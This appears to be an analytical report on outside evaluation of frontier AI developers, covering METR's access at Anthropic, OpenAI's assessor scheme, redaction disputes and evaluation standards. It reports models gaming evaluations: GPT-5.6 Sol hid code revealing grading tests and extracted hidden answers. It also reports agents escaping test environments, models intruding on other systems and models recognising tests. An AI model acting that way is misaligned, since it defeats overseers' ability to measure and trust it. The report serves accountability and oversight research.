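His other comparison, with drug companies, has some evidence behind it. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined many studies of medical research and found that trials with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Standard measures of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. But those sponsors paid directly for research on their own products, so the closer parallel in AI is OpenAI's contract with Epoch or Anthropic's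 with Accenture. Evaluators who depend on donations are at least one step further from that arrangement.

Conservative critics have used the same ties to make a different charge. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), drawing on the *New York Post*, objected when Anthropic asked METR to investigate four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had lived and worked with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder, married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. Blaze also criticised METR because several of its staff came from Oxford, but that is not evidence of a conflict of interest.

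In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company exaggerated the dangers of AI to win rules that would burden its competitors. He was accusing Anthropic rather than evaluators, but the same accusation could easily be made against anyone who shares the company's worries and supplies it with alarming results.

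These critics expect the same network to produce opposite errors. In Bak-Coleman's parable the evaluator ends up too kind to the company, while on Sacks's theory the alarm itself serves the company. Either critic could read a mixed report as proof, such as METR's finding that risk was low but a warning threshold might have been passed. The best test would be to have evaluators from outside the network assess the same model and compare the results, which is one reason the Forum's letter calls for several evaluators with different viewpoints. Its signatories include people from outside the movement, such as Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many claims of imminent catastrophe.

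Close ties may matter most when a company chooses its evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* refers generally to experts who worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. If a company picks people it already knows and trusts, the result could be skewed even if they all report honestly, because the company never invited the people who would have asked different questions.

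Anthropic has chosen an evaluator from outside the network once, when it picked Accenture, which has no particular connection to effective altruism. But the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture would struggle to meet the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR meets that condition much more easily, despite its personal connections.

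## Access to models and the right to publish

METR takes no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company can punish an unwelcome report by cutting METR's pay. Either could still punish METR by withdrawing early access to its models, which METR needs for much of its work and can get only from the company it is assessing.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member and one of the legislators behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had been telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and supports laws she championed, but METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged a similar concern about their own work. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they wrote that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced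 their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its findings.

A company can also reduce access in small steps, which is harder to do with a fee. It can offer a shorter test, an older version of the model or fewer records, and readers will find out only if the evaluator tells them.

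### What evaluators used to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. A tester with black-box access can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view and also lets the tester retrain the model. Until recently, outside testers usually had black-box access, limited information and days rather than weeks. Apollo and the British AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

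These limits affect the results. When a model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the tester needs to know whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Testing a version without the safeguard can show which. Extra time lets evaluators find faults in their own tests, some of which make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Companies have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size, and one who visits several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, on-site reading rooms and escorts. These would probably protect documents, but they do less to protect secrets that an evaluator wants to publish as evidence. The negotiations of autumn 2026 were largely about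 that problem.

### The dispute over editing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch evaluators at work, and another would bar people embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

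Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it normally redacts confidential information. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause is ordinary in commercial work, but it lets the company block publication of any finding that depends on confidential evidence.

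On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reported that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November and divided the work among Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers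 worry it won't be enough* describe the limits on whom the assessors may meet.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| What they see | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, according to each assessor's task |
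| Whom they may speak to | Anthropic's staff, whom the company encourages to talk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Who may cut text | Anthropic, in narrowly defined categories; METR may dispute the cuts in public | OpenAI, for confidential information; Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
| Who may block a finding | Nobody | OpenAI, in some cases: Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
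| How long it lasts | No end date reported | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks; METR's task covers one training run |

Anthropic is creating three tiers for third-party evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

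Starting new evaluators at the lowest level of access is a sensible way to build trust, but it makes access work even more like payment. SecureBio has to write a report that Anthropic can block, knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to promote SecureBio to a higher level. Evaluators must also be competent and independent, and cannot hold Anthropic's shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A strict version of the funding rule would seem to bar Anthropic from paying Accenture directly for its work.

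At OpenAI, Apollo's team of six will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward such subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two reports. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

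METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend to hold a second assessment lasting about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside assessment. Its researchers will look for faults in models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though the company will also publish some of its findings. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this supplements the developer's staff. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a recent takeover target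 is an odd choice to evaluate the company that considered buying it.

### Altman's promise

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics consider the November scheme a retreat from that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

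Mowshowitz considers the four assessments worthwhile but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most serious omission. Such checks are audits rather than evaluations, and ordinary employees' knowledge matters more for them than for any other part of the work.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI also presented the scheme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's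 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The point about standards is weak, since the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had shown that a rival could accept broader terms. But the scheme is a large improvement on what testers had in 2025. Even Transluce's six weeks fall into the longest category in Charnock and colleagues' classification, more than 20 business days. Narrow tasks also suit small teams, which are more likely to answer four specific questions than to complete a general inspection. Altman has not yet kept his promise, though, and OpenAI hasn't said when the access will match it.

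### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

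Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three researchers told OpenAI's safety committees in a letter that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang didn't claim to have been in trouble over evaluators in particular, but warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside groups could be next.

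OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It also reaffirmed that it would bring in outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, unnamed sources had told the Wall Street Journal that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

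Neither side has published documents that settle the matter. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and a company that keeps quiet about employment matters can't easily prove it. But both accounts involve contact with outside safety organisations, so other employees have reason to be cautious whichever is true. If Korbak is right that nobody told him what he had done wrong, his former colleagues can't know which conversations are safe.

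OpenAI's list of approved contacts might help, since employees on it have permission to talk. It doesn't help an unlisted employee with something awkward to report, because contacting the assessors would bring OpenAI into the conversation. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI didn't, and it signed METR up for the November scheme.

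### What access has produced

On 5 November, METR published its most important result from work inside an AI developer. It had asked how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research, because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff interviewed researchers and studied scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and forecasts. Luisa Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR said it had received far more from Anthropic than it expected.

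METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores gave a narrower range, with growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

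Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into a whole company's.

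METR had access to newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, and including them raised its estimate of the acceleration above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had earlier reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The confidence interval easily covers both numbers. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could have mistaken the trend for a single jump, and the three newest internal models make that explanation much less likely.

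METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

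The finding was unwelcome for Anthropic in at least one respect. The company has promised to take steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal development closely by the time those models let it make two years of progress in one year. In August it said it had not reached that point, but Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that it apparently had.

Because Anthropic redacted so much, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic cut any non-public information, but METR could reveal whether anything had been cut and whether the findings depended on it. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced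 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

His argument is serious. If the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing a detailed explanation of how to accelerate it could make things worse. But the argument also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed. A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would give readers another opinion without revealing the methods to rivals.

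The redactions were heavier than in METR's earlier work. In October 2025 METR saw the full version of Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, the four companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. McCandlish said that the November assessment began before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The assessment therefore shows what an evaluator can find with deep access, but it doesn't test the narrower redaction rules Anthropic announced in October.

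Access has also led to smaller corrections. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, then published a second version of its review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. Three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI revealed weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents.

The Hugging Face investigation was less thorough. OpenAI first planned two days on site, but the investigators got six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Better access wouldn't have solved that problem without more people or time.

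### The open letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September sets out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October. The conditions are a useful standard, though evaluators helped to write them and would benefit from the access required.

The first condition is independence and full editorial control. METR nearly meets it at Anthropic, since it takes no fee and can publish without permission, although it uses free tokens from the companies. SecureBio clearly falls short because it needs approval, as does Accenture because of its wider business with Anthropic. At OpenAI, Apollo has fairly good terms, because OpenAI can't remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Transluce has less control, and Goodfire's role is too close to contract work.

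In one sense, OpenAI better meets the call for several evaluators with different viewpoints, with four assessors to Anthropic's one at the highest tier. But each of the four has a separate question, so readers won't be able to compare two answers to the same one, and all four work on alignment and monitoring. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio to assess risks from biological and chemical weapons and was in talks with Hugging Face.

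Under the transparency condition, evaluators should explain their methods, access and terms, and be able to contact the company's board directly. The company should limit non-disclosure agreements. Redaction should have a deadline and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Both companies allow evaluators to disclose redactions, which is an improvement, but neither has announced a deadline or a direct route to the board. Without a deadline, a company could delay an awkward report until after a model's release or a share sale without redacting anything.

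Protection against retaliation is the weakest part of both schemes. The letter's fourth condition calls for secure funding, which METR's donors largely provide, and safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. Neither company has promised to keep an evaluator it dislikes, and such a promise would be hard to enforce because a company could always cite security concerns. The condition also covers only evaluators, so it would not protect an employee who lost a job after one of the candid private conversations with staff that the letter calls for elsewhere.

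Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet this condition, but they exclude model architecture, so METR's access isn't equal if the company's own risk assessors can see it. OpenAI's scheme doesn't meet the condition, because its assessors get only approved contacts and selected records, and no access to Slack.

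### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

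Krell's complaint about numbers is only partly fair. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. The bank employed roughly 260,000 people. At that ratio, six evaluators would be enough for a company of 24,000, and Anthropic is much smaller. But counting employees understates the work, because AI agents produce records far faster than bank clerks do, as the Hugging Face investigators discovered.

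Even large resident teams miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made by its London office. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up warning signs. Examiners who spend years in one bank may also come to see matters as its managers do, so regulators rotate them. Since 2005, American law has barred senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator, but no comparable law covers AI evaluators.

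Rotation would be harder for METR, which had fewer than fifty full-time staff when it took on the work at Anthropic, so six people are already more than a tenth of them. If developers also barred anyone embedded at one company from working at another, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI and would lose some of the benefit of comparing the two companies.

The larger difference is legal power. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can ask them to leave, but a bank can't choose its examiner, refuse to hand over records or end the examination. It also has to pay the OCC a fee based largely on its size. Examiners can question officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime.

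Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank may not normally release them. The OCC, a US bank regulator, doesn't need publicity because it can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only tell other people what it found, so a redaction can take away much of its power.

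## Codified methods and skills

An evaluator whose only power is to publish needs readers to believe that another competent team would have found the same thing. Otherwise a company can dismiss a bad result as one group's opinion, and a good result reassures only people who already trust that group. Accountants and aircraft inspectors address this by writing down how to do the work. AI evaluators have begun to do the same, with help from several governments, but most of their written methods cover simpler tests.

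### One model, three results

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours.

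To find the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, records each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve to the results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes the curve as logistic. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR looks for the values of *h* and *b* that best match the recorded attempts.

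GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its attempts were hard to record. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed METR's grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

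METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. It also calculated the horizon under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of a person's work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

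An invented example shows how a scoring rule can do this. Suppose a model attempts ten four-hour tasks, succeeding honestly on eight, cheating on one and failing one. It also attempts ten 32-hour tasks, succeeding honestly on two, cheating on five and failing three. The fitted horizon is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 23 hours if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, and 118 hours if cheating counts as success. Under the last rule, the model passes 70% of the longest tasks, so the fitted curve reaches 50% success only at far longer tasks, where there is no data. If the model had cheated on one more of the 32-hour tasks instead of failing it, the 118-hour estimate would rise to about 1,100 hours.

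Each rule is defensible. Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieves without cheating, but it underestimates a model that took a shortcut when it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with an ability that may work only on a badly built test. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the remaining attempts were not a fair sample.

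METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. A second evaluator could therefore have chosen a different rule and reached the same conclusion about risk. But METR based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Checking the developer's numbers is one of the main reasons to have an outside evaluator.

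Publishing all three estimates was the right choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that number would not have known how fragile the ranking was.

Two evaluators using METR's standard rule might still get different answers. To agree, they would have to detect the same cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how much a model cheats. The problem is fairly new. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could still give a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

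### Six skills and where to find them written down

Scoring is only one part of an evaluator's work. Much of the general guidance on testing is in AI 800-2, a draft guide from the American standards agency NIST, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. These documents don't cover several of the skills evaluators need.

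1. Test design. An evaluator has to decide exactly what to measure and find tasks that measure it. A multiple-choice exam in virology shows whether a model knows facts, but not whether it could guide a beginner through an experiment. Both documents explain how to choose among existing tests. The Network leaves out how to build new ones.

2. Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail because the tester's instructions confused it or because a safeguard made it refuse. The tester has to adjust the instructions, settings and tools until a poor result says something about the model. Both documents cover this, and the British AI Security Institute has published its own protocol. But NPR reported that SecureBio had only four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

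3. Statistics. The evaluator has to work out how many questions to ask and how much of a score is luck. Both documents give basic advice. In a further publication, AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that allow for differences between questions, and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks.

4. Subject knowledge. Only a chemist can say whether a proposed synthesis would work. Specialists usually write a scoring guide for each test, but there is no general guidance on who counts as a specialist or what to do when two of them disagree.

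5. Security. Evaluators have to keep a model from breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and protect the company's secrets. Some also try to defeat the model's safeguards. The Network advises isolating the environment but leaves out attacks on safeguards. Testers of ordinary software have had manuals for years, including a NIST guide from 2008, written long before anyone could talk a program into misbehaving.

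6. Reading company processes. An auditor has to find out whether staff do what the company's policies say. In 2025 METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading, though they were OpenAI's own answers. Auditors can also use general management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The most detailed proposals for frontier companies come from Brundage and colleagues.

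### What the institutes agreed on

The Network's document began with a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST (2026), members reached a preliminary consensus there on automated evaluations, which are tests that a computer grades, often with another AI model as the judge. They finished the document about seven months later, around a meeting in Seoul. It guides outside evaluators, including new ones, through choosing a test, running it and looking for errors.

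The Network's most specific advice is about elicitation. It warns against adjusting instructions on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If a tester tries twenty sets of instructions and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The Network therefore suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

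The split makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 questions from a 200-question benchmark for the final score, a model that gets 60% of them right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 with all 200. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

Other advice deals with differences that two evaluators might not notice. Companies that host the same model can run it with different limits or at lower numerical precision, which may make it less capable. Answers also vary between runs, even when the tester sets randomness to zero. The Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the host, the code and every setting, and to keep full logs. A second team with those records could find out why its result differed, even if it couldn't reproduce the first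 one. Evaluators should also compare a sample of the AI judge's grades with human grades.

On cheating, the Network recommends isolating the test environment, cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and scanning the records for suspicious behaviour. It doesn't say how to score cheating that still occurs, so an evaluator could follow all of this advice and report 11, 71 or 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

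The Network excludes tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, assessments by subject experts, and measures of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It also excludes studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, and the interpretation of results, such as deciding what to conclude from three incompatible numbers. These exclusions cover much of the best-known evaluators' work. METR's time horizon is a test of agents, and Apollo's work on deception concerns what models tend to do.

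This was a reasonable place to start, since the Network expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests. Many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other guidance on them, including a protocol by METR. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will work on agents next. That will be harder because, as Reuel told NPR, there are new reasons for results to differ at each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together.

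Testing is also harder when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. The Network advises reporting any sign that a model has noticed the test, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. There is no generally accepted way to measure this unspoken awareness.

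### NIST's drafts

NIST released AI 800-2 for comment on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI, and outside evaluators. The guide covers much of the same ground as the Network's document, which borrows heavily from it, but also has a section on analysing and reporting results.

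NIST described the draft's contents as preliminary and asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging. Comments closed on 31 March, and the Network was still citing the first draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws attention to its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. An agent that succeeds once may not succeed again, so two teams that each run a task once can honestly disagree.

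NIST has other guides in progress. In 2025 it published an outline for a general standard on AI testing, intended to fit with international standards. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a separate framework for measuring AI's effects in real use, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An evaluator who wants to follow the American method therefore has several drafts to choose from. NIST doesn't check whether anyone who claims to follow its guidance has done so.

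### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), a scale for how deeply an evaluator looked into a company. Written test methods don't show this. Each level combines a depth of access with the confidence that it can justify.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | A conclusion the auditor could support | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
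| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | "We found no evidence in three weeks that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, several months or more | Part of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure" | Problems in anything outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
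| AAL-3, several years | Everything about all models; internal messages on safety; continuous monitoring | "The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records, including from the computer chips; surprise inspections by several separate teams | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

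By this scale, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, a view of its reasoning, and written answers to questions. METR's eleven weeks of interviews and data analysis at Anthropic in the autumn were closer to AAL-2, though heavy redaction hid much of the evidence from readers.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the higher levels during 2027 if people invested heavily. The 2027 estimate looks optimistic, since they also describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible with current technology.

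The scale is most useful for keeping readers from drawing conclusions about a whole company from an auditor's accurate findings about one system. A company with a well-controlled public model might also have a riskier internal one with access to more tools, or it might relax a safety filter the week after the audit. An auditor who writes "AAL-1" on the report warns readers not to assume that the findings cover other systems or later changes.

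But the scale doesn't specify which tests to run or how to score them, so two auditors at AAL-1 could still get results for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ by a factor of 24. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier audits lack universally accepted criteria detailed enough to apply. Auditors would also be grading their own work, because nobody is responsible for checking the level they claim. A company could advertise "AAL-2" much as others advertise a security certificate.

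### More than 28 ways to audit a system

Research on auditing whole systems is even less settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed work on audits of how an AI model interacts with other software, its users and its surroundings. Of the 4,259 documents it began with, 58 met its criteria. Healthcare was the most common subject, at about a third.

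The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, which aimed to assess 33 different qualities. About two-thirds (65.5%) proposed or described an audit method instead of applying an existing one. At most two documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. Only 26 (44.8%) used the word "auditor", and those rarely said what qualifications an auditor should have.

Some of this variety is harmless. A hospital's diagnostic software and a hiring tool need different tests, and many of the documents describe several people sharing the work, such as a radiologist and a data scientist. But if nobody is called the auditor, it is unclear who is responsible for the conclusion. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, often because outsiders couldn't get the data.

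Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where outside auditors must complete set training, follow a standard and test the whole system when the risk comes from the whole system. The review selected AI audits that looked at whole systems, but most had no outside auditor and followed no established standard. Many also treated a model's performance as if it were the system's. One claimed to assess systems that detect skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. An established audit regime reduces such failures but does not eliminate them. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's control software without adequate review, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

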